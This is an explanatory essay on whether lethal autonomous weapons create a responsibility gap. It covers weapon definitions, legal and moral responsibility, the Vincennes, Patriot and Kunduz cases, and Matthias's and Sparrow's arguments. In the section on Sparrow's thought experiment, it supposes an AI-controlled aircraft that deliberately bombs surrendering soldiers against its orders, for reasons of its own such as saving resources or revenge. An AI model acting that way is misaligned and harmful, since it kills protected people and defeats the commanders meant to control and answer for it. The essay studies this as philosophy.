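# Accountability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Should Weapons That Cannot Be Punished Be Built?

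## What autonomous weapons are, and what it means to answer for a killing

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without a human operator intervening. Navies have carried simple ones since the 1980s. One of critics' several objections is that a war is just only if somebody can answer for each person wrongly killed, and a weapon cannot stand trial or serve a sentence. On this view, nobody should build such a weapon if no human being could fairly be tried in its place. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), a UN conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules. The question is whether demanding an identifiable responsible person would stop states from building autonomous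 weapons, limit how they use them, or only make them record someone's name.

### Which steps run without a human

Before any shot, someone or something has to find an object, work out what it is, follow it and choose it as the target. Soldiers call the whole sequence, including the firing, the kill chain. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes autonomy as a spectrum that depends on how much control an operator keeps over identifying, tracking and engaging targets. A weapon can therefore be highly automated without being an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with the law of war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that both selects a target and applies force to it without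 human intervention. This excludes systems that only steer themselves or lock on to something a person has already chosen. A weapon can meet the definition without using artificial intelligence.

A pilot can pick out an enemy aircraft, fire a homing missile and turn away while the missile's seeker guides it to the target. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that set American definitions and that the White House ordered the Pentagon to review in 2026, classes such "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous because a person selected the target. The classification also depends partly on how crews fire the missile. They must follow procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, can detect only the target they chose.

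The directive also lets an operator choose a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. An officer who sends munitions after any tank of that model, rather than a particular formation, has left the machine to select the target. This distinction can be hard to apply. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the original order still allows the drones to hunt for them one by one.

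The Phalanx, an automatic gun on warships, is much further along the spectrum. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, first installed on the USS Coral Sea in 1980 to shoot down missiles and aircraft that have got past a fleet's other defences. It searches, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages by itself, then checks whether it has destroyed the target. Against missiles it fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, enough for about twenty seconds. The World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017) explained that militaries meant such defensive systems to fire on their own only when people would have too little time to respond. A human supervisor can usually break off the engagement. The Pentagon calls such a weapon "operator-supervised", but it still counts as autonomous because it can select and engage targets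 without an operator's approval.

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar emissions. The World Economic Forum noted that in 2017 loitering weapons were the only offensive type known to be able to acquire and engage targets autonomously, and that people set the area, flying time and category of target in advance. By contrast, operators flew earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 until the final dive, although it could keep following a selected target if the radio link failed. The Altius drones made by the US company Anduril can recognise and track targets themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final decision on each attack. A change of orders could turn a semi-autonomous weapon with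 this kind of hardware into an autonomous one.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets to people, who then decide whether to attack. It might search hours of surveillance footage and return a ranked list of buildings. The software does much of the identifying, but humans still select and engage the targets, so the ICRC excludes such tools from its definition of autonomous weapons. On paper, this makes them sharply different from a Harpy, but in practice the difference depends on how much time and information the person has before approving an attack.

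How new the problem looks also depends on the definition. The ICRC counts landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because the victim's footstep sets off the explosion and no human intervenes. The Department of Defense excludes mines from its directive. People who agree on every fact may therefore disagree about whether autonomous weapons have been killing people for a century or have barely arrived.

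The most important fact for responsibility is that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the particular person or object it strikes. The user supplies, or accepts from the manufacturer, what the ICRC calls a target profile, such as a shape, a heat or radar signature, or a speed and direction of travel. After activation, anything that matches the profile triggers a strike, and the user probably will not know beforehand when or where it will happen. A rifleman who kills the wrong man at least aimed at him, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon did not aim at anyone in particular.

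### Kinds of responsibility

Asking who is responsible for a death can mean several things. A story in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a philosophical handbook chapter, helps to separate them. A scientist is working with a glass tube of poison when a fly gets into her eye. She stumbles, the tube breaks and many of her colleagues die. She is causally responsible because she played a part in the events that killed them, but few people would condemn her. If she instead belonged to a terrorist group and dropped the tube on purpose, the physical events would be nearly the same, but she would also be morally responsible, meaning that she would be a proper candidate for blame and punishment. Role responsibility refers to the duties that come with a position. If it was her job to check the tubes for cracks and she skipped the check, others may blame her for that even though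 she meant no harm.

The chapter lists the classical conditions for moral responsibility. The person must have helped to cause the outcome, been able to weigh the options and decide, and known what might follow. Ignorance is no excuse if she had a duty to find out. Some philosophers add that she must have kept control over events once they were under way, and this condition is a main point of dispute about autonomous weapons.

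Legal responsibility has its own forms. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition over a valley for two hours to destroy mobile radars, and it dives on an ambulance whose radio equipment emits a similar signal. Many people are causally responsible, including the programmers, the manufacturer, the officer who bought the weapon and the commander.

- Criminal responsibility falls on an individual whom a court convicts and sentences. The prosecution must normally prove *mens rea*, the mental state, such as intent or knowledge, that the crime requires.
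- Civil liability is about compensation. The families of the ambulance crew might sue the manufacturer or the army. In many legal systems they would have less to prove than a prosecutor would, and for some kinds of harm they need not prove fault at all. Nobody goes to prison.
- State responsibility falls on the country whose forces launched the munition. If the strike broke international law, that country owes reparation, whichever of its officers was to blame and even if none was.

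The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, treats state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility as the two main frameworks in international law for autonomous weapons. According to *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, a state can be responsible for using a system wrongfully and also for failing, while developing or buying one, to ensure that it complies with the law.

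Accountability means being liable to explain an act and to bear a sanction for it if it was wrong. It can fail even where moral responsibility is plain. The same handbook chapter describes a walker who steps in chewing gum and will never find out who dropped it, though that person deserves a reprimand. It also describes the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized outside Zeebrugge in March 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crewman had gone to sleep with the doors open, another person had not checked them, and the designers had made mistakes. Many people were at fault, and it was hard to work out how much of the blame belonged to each. A responsibility gap, by contrast, is a harm for which it seems that somebody should answer, though nobody fairly can. Better records and a more determined investigation would help with the gum and the ferry, but not with a true gap, because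 there would be no culprit to find.

### What punishment is for

The oldest reason for punishing people is desert, the idea that a person who knowingly did a serious wrong ought to suffer in proportion to it, whether or not any good comes of it. Desert rules out scapegoats, because a court that jails a blameless officer on the grounds that somebody had to be punished gives nobody what they deserve.

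Deterrence instead aims to prevent future harm. The prospect of prison gives a commander a reason to check the map again, but it works only on someone who can understand the threat and act on it. Deterrence depends less strictly on guilt than desert does. Always punishing the commander, however careful she was, might make commanders very cautious, but it would be unjust to some of them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that prevention need not involve punishment: if a programmer can repair the fault that caused a bad outcome, the repair may be enough to stop a repetition. That seems right about repetition, but repair gives nobody a reason to take care before the first death, which is a large part of the purpose of threatening punishment.

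When a community punishes a killer, it also declares publicly that the killing was wrong and that the victim mattered. The chapter argues that a community can affirm this in other ways, most obviously with a funeral. That example is too weak for the argument, since mourners honour the dead whether or not anyone wronged them. An official finding that a strike was unlawful, with an apology to the family, would be a better example, because it would condemn the killing without punishing anyone.

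### The rules of war, and why an accident is not a crime

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. It permits soldiers to kill enemy soldiers, and an attack that also kills civilians can be lawful. The rules that matter most here, as the ICRC states them, are distinction, proportionality and precautions.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians keep their protection except while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or are too badly hurt to fight. Objects can also change status. A warship is always a military objective, but a civilian truck that an army borrows to move troops is one only while the army uses it that way.

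Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attackers anticipate. No formula exists for comparing the two, so somebody has to judge. Attackers must also take precautions to protect civilians in every attack. They must verify the target as far as feasible, choose weapons and methods that spare civilians, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time.

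With an autonomous weapon, the user has to do most of this judging early. The ICRC holds that an attack begins when the weapon is activated, though it acknowledges that views differ. On this view, the user must be satisfied at activation about every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active.

All of these tests concern what the attackers expected, could have foreseen and could feasibly have done when they made their decision. A civilian's death does not by itself prove that anyone broke the law. If the commander in the valley had good intelligence that no civilians were there, used a well-tested munition and kept watch over it as best she could, the ambulance crew died in a terrible accident. If she could reasonably have expected civilian vehicles to set the weapon off and activated it anyway, she made an indiscriminate attack, which is a violation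 her state must answer for. The ICRC gives nearly the same example, with troop carriers as the intended targets. To convict her of a war crime, a prosecutor would also have to prove the required *mens rea*, which is easy if she knew about the ambulance and wanted it hit, but much harder if she was merely careless.

It is harder to call a mistaken strike an accident when the people who fielded the autonomous weapon knew that some strikes would go wrong. The Department of Defense lists coding errors, jamming, enemy decoys and ordinary human error among the causes of weapon failure, and it requires designers to reduce the risk of unintended engagements to acceptable levels, not to zero. It is unclear how much foreseen error international humanitarian law allows a commander to accept. In a post published by the ICRC (2023), researchers on accountability warned that violations involving autonomous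 weapons will remain hard to identify until states clarify what the law permits, requires and prohibits. Without agreement that the law was broken, a court has no violation for which to hold anyone responsible.

### Three readings of the question

The claim that no weapon should kill unless somebody can answer for the killing may be a call to ban building weapons that fail this test. Read this way, it is addressed to defence ministries and manufacturers before any war starts. It fits the belief that the accountability gap is part of the weapon, so that nobody could fairly take the blame however carefully the weapon was used. States have banned whole types of weapon before. They prohibited blinding lasers in 1995, before armies had widely adopted them, and in 1997 most states agreed to give up anti-personnel landmines.

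The same claim may instead set a condition on use. States could then own autonomous weapons, but a commander could activate one only where she understood its likely effects well enough to answer for them. In practice, that means limits on the kind of target, the area, the length of the mission and the presence of civilians, and a way to switch the weapon off. The demand for meaningful human control is mostly a demand for such conditions. It requires people to understand and influence a weapon's use of force enough to answer for it. A government can also combine a ban with conditions. The ICRC recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restricting all others, though it bases this on the rules on targeting and its paper does not cover accountability.

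On the third reading, the claim requires only that someone be named as responsible. The weapon's design and mission stay the same, but before it is used, someone goes on record as the person who will answer for it. How much this changes depends on whether that person has the time, information and authority to refuse, or signs only because the form requires a signature. Official statements already come close to this reading without naming anybody. Under the Department of Defense's ethical principles, personnel remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality* reports widespread though not unanimous agreement, in principles drawn up by a UN expert group, that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use force and that machines cannot bear it. SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development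 and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes this as undisputed, but adds that how to hold a person responsible in practice had not featured strongly in the policy debate.

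## Who was punished when older weapons killed the wrong people, 1988 to 2015

The claim that nobody could fairly answer for an autonomous weapon's mistakes is partly a comparison with war as people already fight it. Letting machines choose targets would take away something valuable if courts regularly tried soldiers for mistaken killings, but the loss would be smaller, or at least of a different kind, if courts hardly ever did. Official investigators described in detail mistaken killings in the Persian Gulf in 1988, in the Iraq war in 2003 and in Afghanistan in 2015. American forces fired the shots every time, so the cases are weak evidence about other armies, but they are useful because computers did very different amounts of the work in each.

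### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. An Iranian Airbus bound for Dubai took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield, and flew towards the ship. The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles that can track many aircraft at once but relies on the crew to identify them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructed the airliner's seven minutes in the air largely from the ship's data tapes.

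According to the tapes, Aegis tracked the airliner correctly throughout. The airliner was climbing steadily inside its air corridor and transmitting a civilian identification code, but the crew came to believe otherwise. A sailor checking codes on a separate console had to move its search range by hand to keep up with an aircraft, and he left it at Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. He probably picked up a military plane on the ground there, and he announced an F-14 fighter. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be a commercial flight. The captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show he had heard.

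Shortly before the launch, another sailor began reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his screen would have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested that, under stress and already sure that an attack was coming, he unconsciously distorted the readings to fit that expectation, an error they called "scenario fulfillment". The airliner did not reply to the ship's radio warnings. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. His two missiles killed all 290 people on board.

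Fogarty thought that Rogers might have held his fire if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. But Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy and recommended no discipline, because Rogers had acted prudently on what his crew told him. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, agreed about Rogers but not about the air-warfare officer who had passed on the false reports. That officer could have exposed the error by glancing at the screen in front of him, and Crist issued him a letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, advised withdrawing it. He argued that the officer was not culpable and that such letters were meant as private lessons. The Secretary of Defense agreed, so the letter, the only sanction in the case, was withdrawn after two weeks. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, for letting an airliner fly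 into an area of combat.

The United States later agreed to pay the families of the Iranian victims $61.8 million, or $213,103.45 per passenger, according to The Black Vault, an online archive of declassified documents. It paid voluntarily (*ex gratia*) and did not admit legal liability.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile defence system, left much more of the judgement to software. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq its task was to stop ballistic missiles, but its crews could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. Early on 23 March, a crew in Kuwait saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The object was a British Tornado jet descending towards its base, and both men aboard died. On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan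 White, who was flying a US Navy F/A-18C (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot had classified one of the two jets as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

A British board of inquiry investigated the loss of the Tornado. It cleared the Patriot crew of breaking any rule and listed eight contributory factors, according to the Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The Patriot software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were based on missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado's identification transponder was not responding, probably because of a power failure that gave its crew no warning. The battery's communications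 equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the Patriot crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed, but they had been trained to engage early and trust the system.

The Defense Science Board called Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic". That made sense against a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot had nine ballistic missiles to engage amid some 41,000 coalition flights. Software that mistook only one flight in 4,000 for a missile would have raised about ten false alarms, roughly one for each real missile. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, which matches a total of two friendly aircraft and nine missiles engaged.

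The crews were also badly prepared to doubt the machine. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied". The Army had partly taught its crews to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

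Neither the British summary nor the Defense Science Board's blames an individual or mentions a prosecution, a reprimand or compensation. Caplin (2004), the British defence minister who announced the findings to Parliament, said "no single cause was to blame". The dead were coalition airmen rather than civilians, so any charge would more likely have been negligence under military law than a war crime. The proposed remedies were technical and organisational, including a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure and more control for Patriot operators.

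### The Kunduz hospital

In the Kunduz airstrike, people did nearly all the work of identifying the target. On the night of 2 October 2015, an AC-130U gunship, a large aircraft that circles its target while firing, flew to support US Special Forces in the Afghan city, which the Taliban had seized days earlier. Afghan troops were about to raid a Taliban-held compound some 400 metres from a trauma hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders). U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016), by an Army general and his team, describes how the crew mistook the hospital for the compound.

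The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early, without its usual briefing material. A communications system failed on the way, and the emailed list of protected sites never reached the crew. To avoid a threat from the ground, they took measures that made their sensors less accurate. The coordinates they received for the compound led them to an empty field, so they searched nearby and found the hospital. They asked the air controller on the ground whether this was the target. He checked with his commander, who checked with the Afghans, and said that it was, though neither American could see the building.

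When the gunship later moved back overhead, a crew member re-entered the coordinates and saw a different compound. But the controller described a walled compound, and later a T-shaped building, which fitted the hospital well enough that the crew kept it as their target. General John Campbell, then the American commander in Afghanistan, told reporters that the crew were "fixated on the physical description" (Connecticut Public, 2015). According to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan, one crew member voiced concern that the ground force had been vague about the target and about what it wanted done.

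The crew watched the hospital for 68 minutes and saw no hostile act. They opened fire at 2:08 a.m. and fired 211 rounds over the next half hour. Doctors Without Borders reached American officers by phone at 2:19, but the firing continued until 2:38. The investigators counted 30 dead. Doctors Without Borders (2016) later put the number at 42, including 14 of its own staff.

The investigators were much harsher than Fogarty had been. MSF had given the military the hospital's location, at least 35 people had received it by email, and the Pentagon's no-strike list had included the site for almost a year. The investigators found that the ground commander and the aircraft commander both had a "duty to know" that the building was protected, and that neither had distinguished civilians from combatants. They also found that the ground commander had wilfully broken the rules of engagement. He could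 authorise fire only in defence, yet he ordered a strike to "soften the target" for Afghan troops who were nine kilometres away and not under attack.

The military decided not to call the strike a war crime because he had not knowingly attacked a hospital, although he had knowingly exceeded his orders. In U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016), the military acknowledged that some personnel had failed to comply with the law of armed conflict, but said the label "war crimes" is typically reserved for intentional acts. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness can be enough.

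Commanders disciplined 16 people, including a general, over the airstrike on the MSF trauma center in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The measures ranged from counselling and retraining to reprimands and removal from command. Nobody faced criminal charges or a court martial, according to Fox News' *About 16 military disciplines in Afghanistan hospital attack* (2016), though a reprimand can end a military career. The military withheld all the names. According to U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, the military did not prosecute because the errors were unintentional and equipment failures were a mitigating factor.

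The military also made condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families and approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. WGBH's *16 U.S. Service Members Disciplined in Mistaken Airstrikes on Afghan Hospital* (2016) reported that Zabihullah Niazi, a nurse who lost an eye and an arm, received $3,000 and called it "insulting".

### Where the blame went

None of the official accounts of these killings reports a criminal trial, although people were at the controls in every case. Reviewers excused them for opposing reasons. In the *Vincennes* case, they thought it reasonable for Rogers to rely on his crew's mistaken reports rather than on the computer, which was right. In Kuwait, the British board accepted that the soldiers had followed their rules in believing a computer that was wrong. Each excuse is fair to people who had at most a few minutes to decide, but together they allow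 an operator to escape blame both for missing a correct reading and for trusting a false one.

The designers were not blamed either. When a design was at fault, engineers got a list of improvements to make, but nobody was reprimanded. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* took its headline from early leaks of Fogarty's findings, but Fogarty and Crowe also wanted changes to Aegis. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers used could not show altitude in real time, which made a false report of a descent harder to catch. The British board found the Patriot criteria too broad but did not publicly ask who had chosen them.

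Some of this leniency may come from who was judging. Campbell ordered the Kunduz investigation, decided which of its findings to approve and disciplined most of the people it identified. He rejected several general findings as unrelated to the direct cause of the strike. The Pentagon did not provide the international investigation that MSF demanded. A prosecutor outside the chain of command might have reached the same decisions, but the families would have had more reason to accept them.

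Accountability also includes having to explain what happened, and the machines' recordings helped with that. Crowe first told the public that the Iranian airliner had been diving and was outside its usual corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported Fogarty's finding that it had been climbing and was inside the corridor. Without the tapes, the crew's sincere but false memories might have become the official history. An autonomous weapon could keep equally good records, so letting it make decisions might make killings easier to explain, even as it became harder to find anyone to punish.

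### Someone who could have been tried

Supporters of autonomous weapons can take this record as proof that there is little accountability to lose. Opponents have a good reply, which is that accountability was possible at Kunduz and the authorities chose not to exercise it fully. Investigators had identified the people involved and found that two commanders had a duty to know what they were attacking, and that one of them had deliberately exceeded his orders. Dereliction of duty is an offence under American military law, so a commander could have sent the case to a court martial. Opponents argue that with an autonomous weapon, even a determined and independent prosecutor would find nobody whom it was fair to convict.

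How much this difference matters depends on what punishment is for. If wrongdoers deserve to suffer, it matters a great deal, since the Kunduz families can at least say that particular people escaped what they deserved. It matters less for deterrence, because people soon stop fearing a threat that nobody carries out. In a statement quoted by Noema, MSF complained of a "lack of meaningful accountability" that was unlikely to deter future violations. That goes a little too far, because a reprimand can damage a career, but an officer who studied these cases would not expect prison for an honest mistake.

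The Patriot shootdowns don't fit this distinction well. The soldiers who killed the British crew had followed their rules, had a minute to act and had learned to trust a system that misled them, so convicting them would have been unfair. Somebody further away may have been at fault. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that the military had never properly fixed the transponder system, whose failures had shown up in many exercises. If an official neglected a duty there, that official might have been prosecuted, but it would have been hard to connect someone so far from the battery to three particular deaths. If everyone behaved reasonably, the shootdowns were either accidents or an early responsibility gap, even though soldiers were still in charge of the weapon. Anyone who calls them a gap has to accept that the case against autonomous weapons also counts against Patriot as the Army ran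 it in 2003.

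## The argument that nobody could fairly be held responsible, 2004 to 2007

The British board that investigated the loss of the Tornado could identify a faulty rule because engineers had written down what Patriot should treat as an anti-radiation missile. A machine that has learned its behaviour may contain no such rule. Andreas Matthias, of the University of Kassel's computing centre in Germany, argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that it can be unfair to hold anybody responsible for what such a machine does. Nearly all his examples were civilian. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons and became the best-known case against armies using them.

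### Machines that learn in use

Matthias starts from the familiar idea that people are responsible only for what they could control and foresee. He thinks a machine's operating manual determines who had control. The manual describes what the machine will do in normal use, so an operator who follows it can predict the results and accepts responsibility for them. A man who burns his house down with an ordinary candle is to blame for the fire, but the manufacturer is to blame if the candle explodes, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

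Occasionally nobody is to blame for an accident. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who is steering a vehicle on Mars. Her radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody would hold her responsible, and society would bear the cost, as it does with other accidents. Matthias then changes the example so that the vehicle steers itself and learns. Each time it crosses a stretch of ground, it stores a picture of the terrain and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these records to choose later routes. If this vehicle falls into a hole, the operator can say that none of her commands sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sensible and free of bugs, and that the choice of route depended on records the vehicle collected after landing.

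Learning also makes a machine harder to check. Engineers can read and correct the rules in an expert system. A neural network learns from examples and stores what it learns as a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its makers have to test it on sample inputs. If training stops before the machine goes into service, the tests describe the machine that people will use, but they go out of date if it keeps learning by trial and error on the job, as some lift-control systems do. Such a system is bound to make mistakes, because it has to try schedules that may turn out worse in order to improve. Its manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually fall, but could not have predicted that it would leave an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour.

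Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to answer for them, and he calls this the responsibility gap. He treats moral and legal responsibility together. He mentions weapons only in passing, listing missile targeting systems among the machines that act out of their makers' sight.

One of Matthias's weaker examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer when a healthy patient gets a false alarm, provided the limitation was clearly known. That seems right, but somebody chose to use a program with a known weakness, presumably because a doubtful diagnosis was better than none. In a footnote he attributes that choice to society as a whole, but if a health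 ministry had approved the program, it could be asked to explain and defend the decision. The learning vehicle on Mars is a better example, because what it would learn there was not yet settled when anyone approved it.

Matthias considered giving up learning machines but dismissed the idea as unrealistic, since tasks such as traffic control and medical diagnosis are too complicated for simpler programs. He wanted new moral and legal ways of dealing with the responsibility gap, rather than a ban.

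### The argument step by step

Sparrow was writing while the US Army planned a largely robotic force, called Future Combat Systems, for 2012. He did not object to the "fire and forget" weapons of the time, which he thought raised no ethical questions that other long-range weapons did not. He was worried about what might come next: weapons with enough artificial intelligence to choose targets for reasons of their own, to form and revise something like beliefs and desires, and to learn from experience. His argument about them can be laid out like this:

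1. A war is fought justly only if it is possible to hold somebody justly responsible, morally and legally, for the deaths that occur in it.
2. When a weapon really chooses its own targets, it is unjust to hold its programmers responsible for the deaths, because they could neither control nor predict its choices.
3. It is also unjust to hold the commanding officer responsible, because the officer's orders did not determine what the weapon did.
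4. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. There is no other candidate.
6. So it is impossible to hold anyone justly responsible for the deaths such a weapon causes.
7. So it is unethical to use such weapons in war.

Premises 2 to 4 are Sparrow's trilemma. In the paper, Sparrow considers only these three candidates and does not state premise 5. He leaves out the minister who bought the weapon, the official who certified it and the state itself. In *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, a post for the US Naval Academy's ethics centre, Robillard (2025) also sets the argument out as numbered premises and calls it one of the most popular arguments that autonomous weapons are wrong in principle. Such an objection would apply even to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

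### The bombing of the surrendering soldiers

Sparrow tests the candidates for responsibility on an imaginary war crime. An aircraft controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signaled their surrender. Sparrow stipulates that the aircraft had full knowledge of the situation and did not misidentify the men or misunderstand its orders. It also had reasons for the attack. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that killing them would frighten other enemy soldiers, or it may have wanted revenge for robots that the enemy had recently destroyed. A human pilot who did the same would immediately be charged with a war crime.

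Under these stipulations, everyone did their job and the machine committed the crime, so the case lacks the kind of human fault that investigators found at Kunduz.

Sparrow first considers blaming the programmers, since the weapon was presumably not supposed to behave like this. He thinks this would be fair only if they had been negligent, and he gives two reasons why they might not have been. First, they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case those who sent it into battle anyway took on the responsibility. Second, an autonomous system is by definition able to make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Only the second reason helps to create a gap in responsibility, because the first passes responsibility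 to the army.

The commanding officer is the obvious person to blame, and Sparrow reports that the armed forces preferred this answer. An officer who orders an artillery barrage knows that some shells may land in the wrong place and is responsible if they do. Sparrow accepts the comparison with artillery for weapons that are merely unpredictable. But armies buy smart weapons because they expect them to hit the right targets more reliably than shells do, so he argues that autonomy must mean the weapon could do something other than what its orders called for, even if it rarely does, and not just that it is hard to predict. Once a weapon really chooses its own targets, he thinks it is unfair to punish the officer for its choices.

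The argument depends heavily on the word "could", and Sparrow admits that its meaning here "must remain somewhat mysterious" because explaining it would take a theory of free will. If it means only that there is some chance of a wrong attack, the comparison with artillery holds and the officer is responsible. She is excused only if the machine's choice comes between her order and the deaths as another person's free decision would. Sparrow assumes, without explaining how, that a machine could make such a choice. Later critics have mostly attacked the argument at this point, by identifying faults of the officer's or the programmer's own.

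Sparrow argues that punishing a machine would require making it suffer, in a way that would move us to pity if we learned it was innocent. He does not expect any machine to be capable of such suffering in the foreseeable future. A machine that was capable of it would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human soldier would still put a person at risk.

### The comparison with child soldiers

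*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), also by Robillard, calls it incoherent to say that an autonomous weapon makes real decisions yet bears no responsibility for them. If the machine really decides, it ought to be responsible, and if it does not, the people behind it ought to be.

Sparrow had already tried to answer this with the example of child soldiers. Children make choices and do not always do as they are told, so their commanders do not fully control them. But they do not grasp the full moral meaning of killing or the connection between their crime and a punishment, so it would be wrong to punish them. Sparrow's concern is that the child could choose otherwise, not that the child is unreliable. Sending a child to assassinate a particular person might be a more dependable way of killing him than dropping a bomb from a great height.

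Sparrow therefore imagines a scale. Things with little or no autonomy are at the bottom, and the person who put them in place is responsible for them. Fully responsible adults are at the top. The region between has blurred edges, and an agent in it decides too much for others to answer for its actions but understands too little to answer for them itself. Sparrow can easily imagine weapons becoming autonomous enough to enter this region, but finds it hard to imagine them ever becoming fully responsible.

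The example of child soldiers does answer the charge of incoherence, because children make decisions for which they are not fully responsible. It is much less convincing about the adults. Sparrow writes that when child armies kill civilians, nobody is responsible for the deaths. Most people would say that the warlord who armed the children is responsible, and Simpson and Müller (2015) make that objection in *Just War and Robots' Killings*. The trilemma needs two claims, that an agent can decide without being responsible and that whoever sends such an agent into battle also escapes responsibility, and the comparison shows only the first.

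### Why somebody must be able to answer

Just war theory is the tradition of thought about when it is right to go to war and how to fight one. Its rules on how to fight, called *jus in bello*, include the principles of distinction and proportionality. Sparrow argues that it must be possible to hold someone responsible for each death, either as one of these rules or as a condition that all of them presuppose.

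Sparrow's main reason for requiring that someone be responsible is respect for the enemy. Soldiers may kill their enemies, but they owe them at least that somebody accepts responsibility for the decision, or can be made to. Otherwise, he writes, they treat the enemy like vermin. He argues that the families of the dead are entitled to know who killed their relatives and why, and that the rules of war make little sense unless they apply to someone, since a ban on attacking civilians must forbid somebody to attack them. He also argues that if nobody could identify those responsible for war crimes, prosecutions would end and people would fight much more brutally.

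The requirement is that somebody could justly be held responsible, even if nobody ever is. The lack of trials after the *Vincennes*, Patriot and Kunduz killings is therefore not a counterexample. It does weaken the argument from consequences, since rare prosecutions deter little.

Sparrow wants someone to be responsible for every death in war, including lawful ones. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, connect this requirement with the philosopher Michael Walzer's remark that where there are recognisable war crimes "there must be recognizable criminals", but Walzer's remark concerns only crimes. Sparrow needs the broader requirement because he accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is to blame for them. He objects only to a weapon whose nature makes it "typically impossible" to hold anyone responsible for its casualties.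 If he were concerned only with atrocities, a weapon that committed an atrocity in one of every ten thousand attacks would hardly fit that description. It fits if the weapon's own choice comes between the officer and every person it kills.

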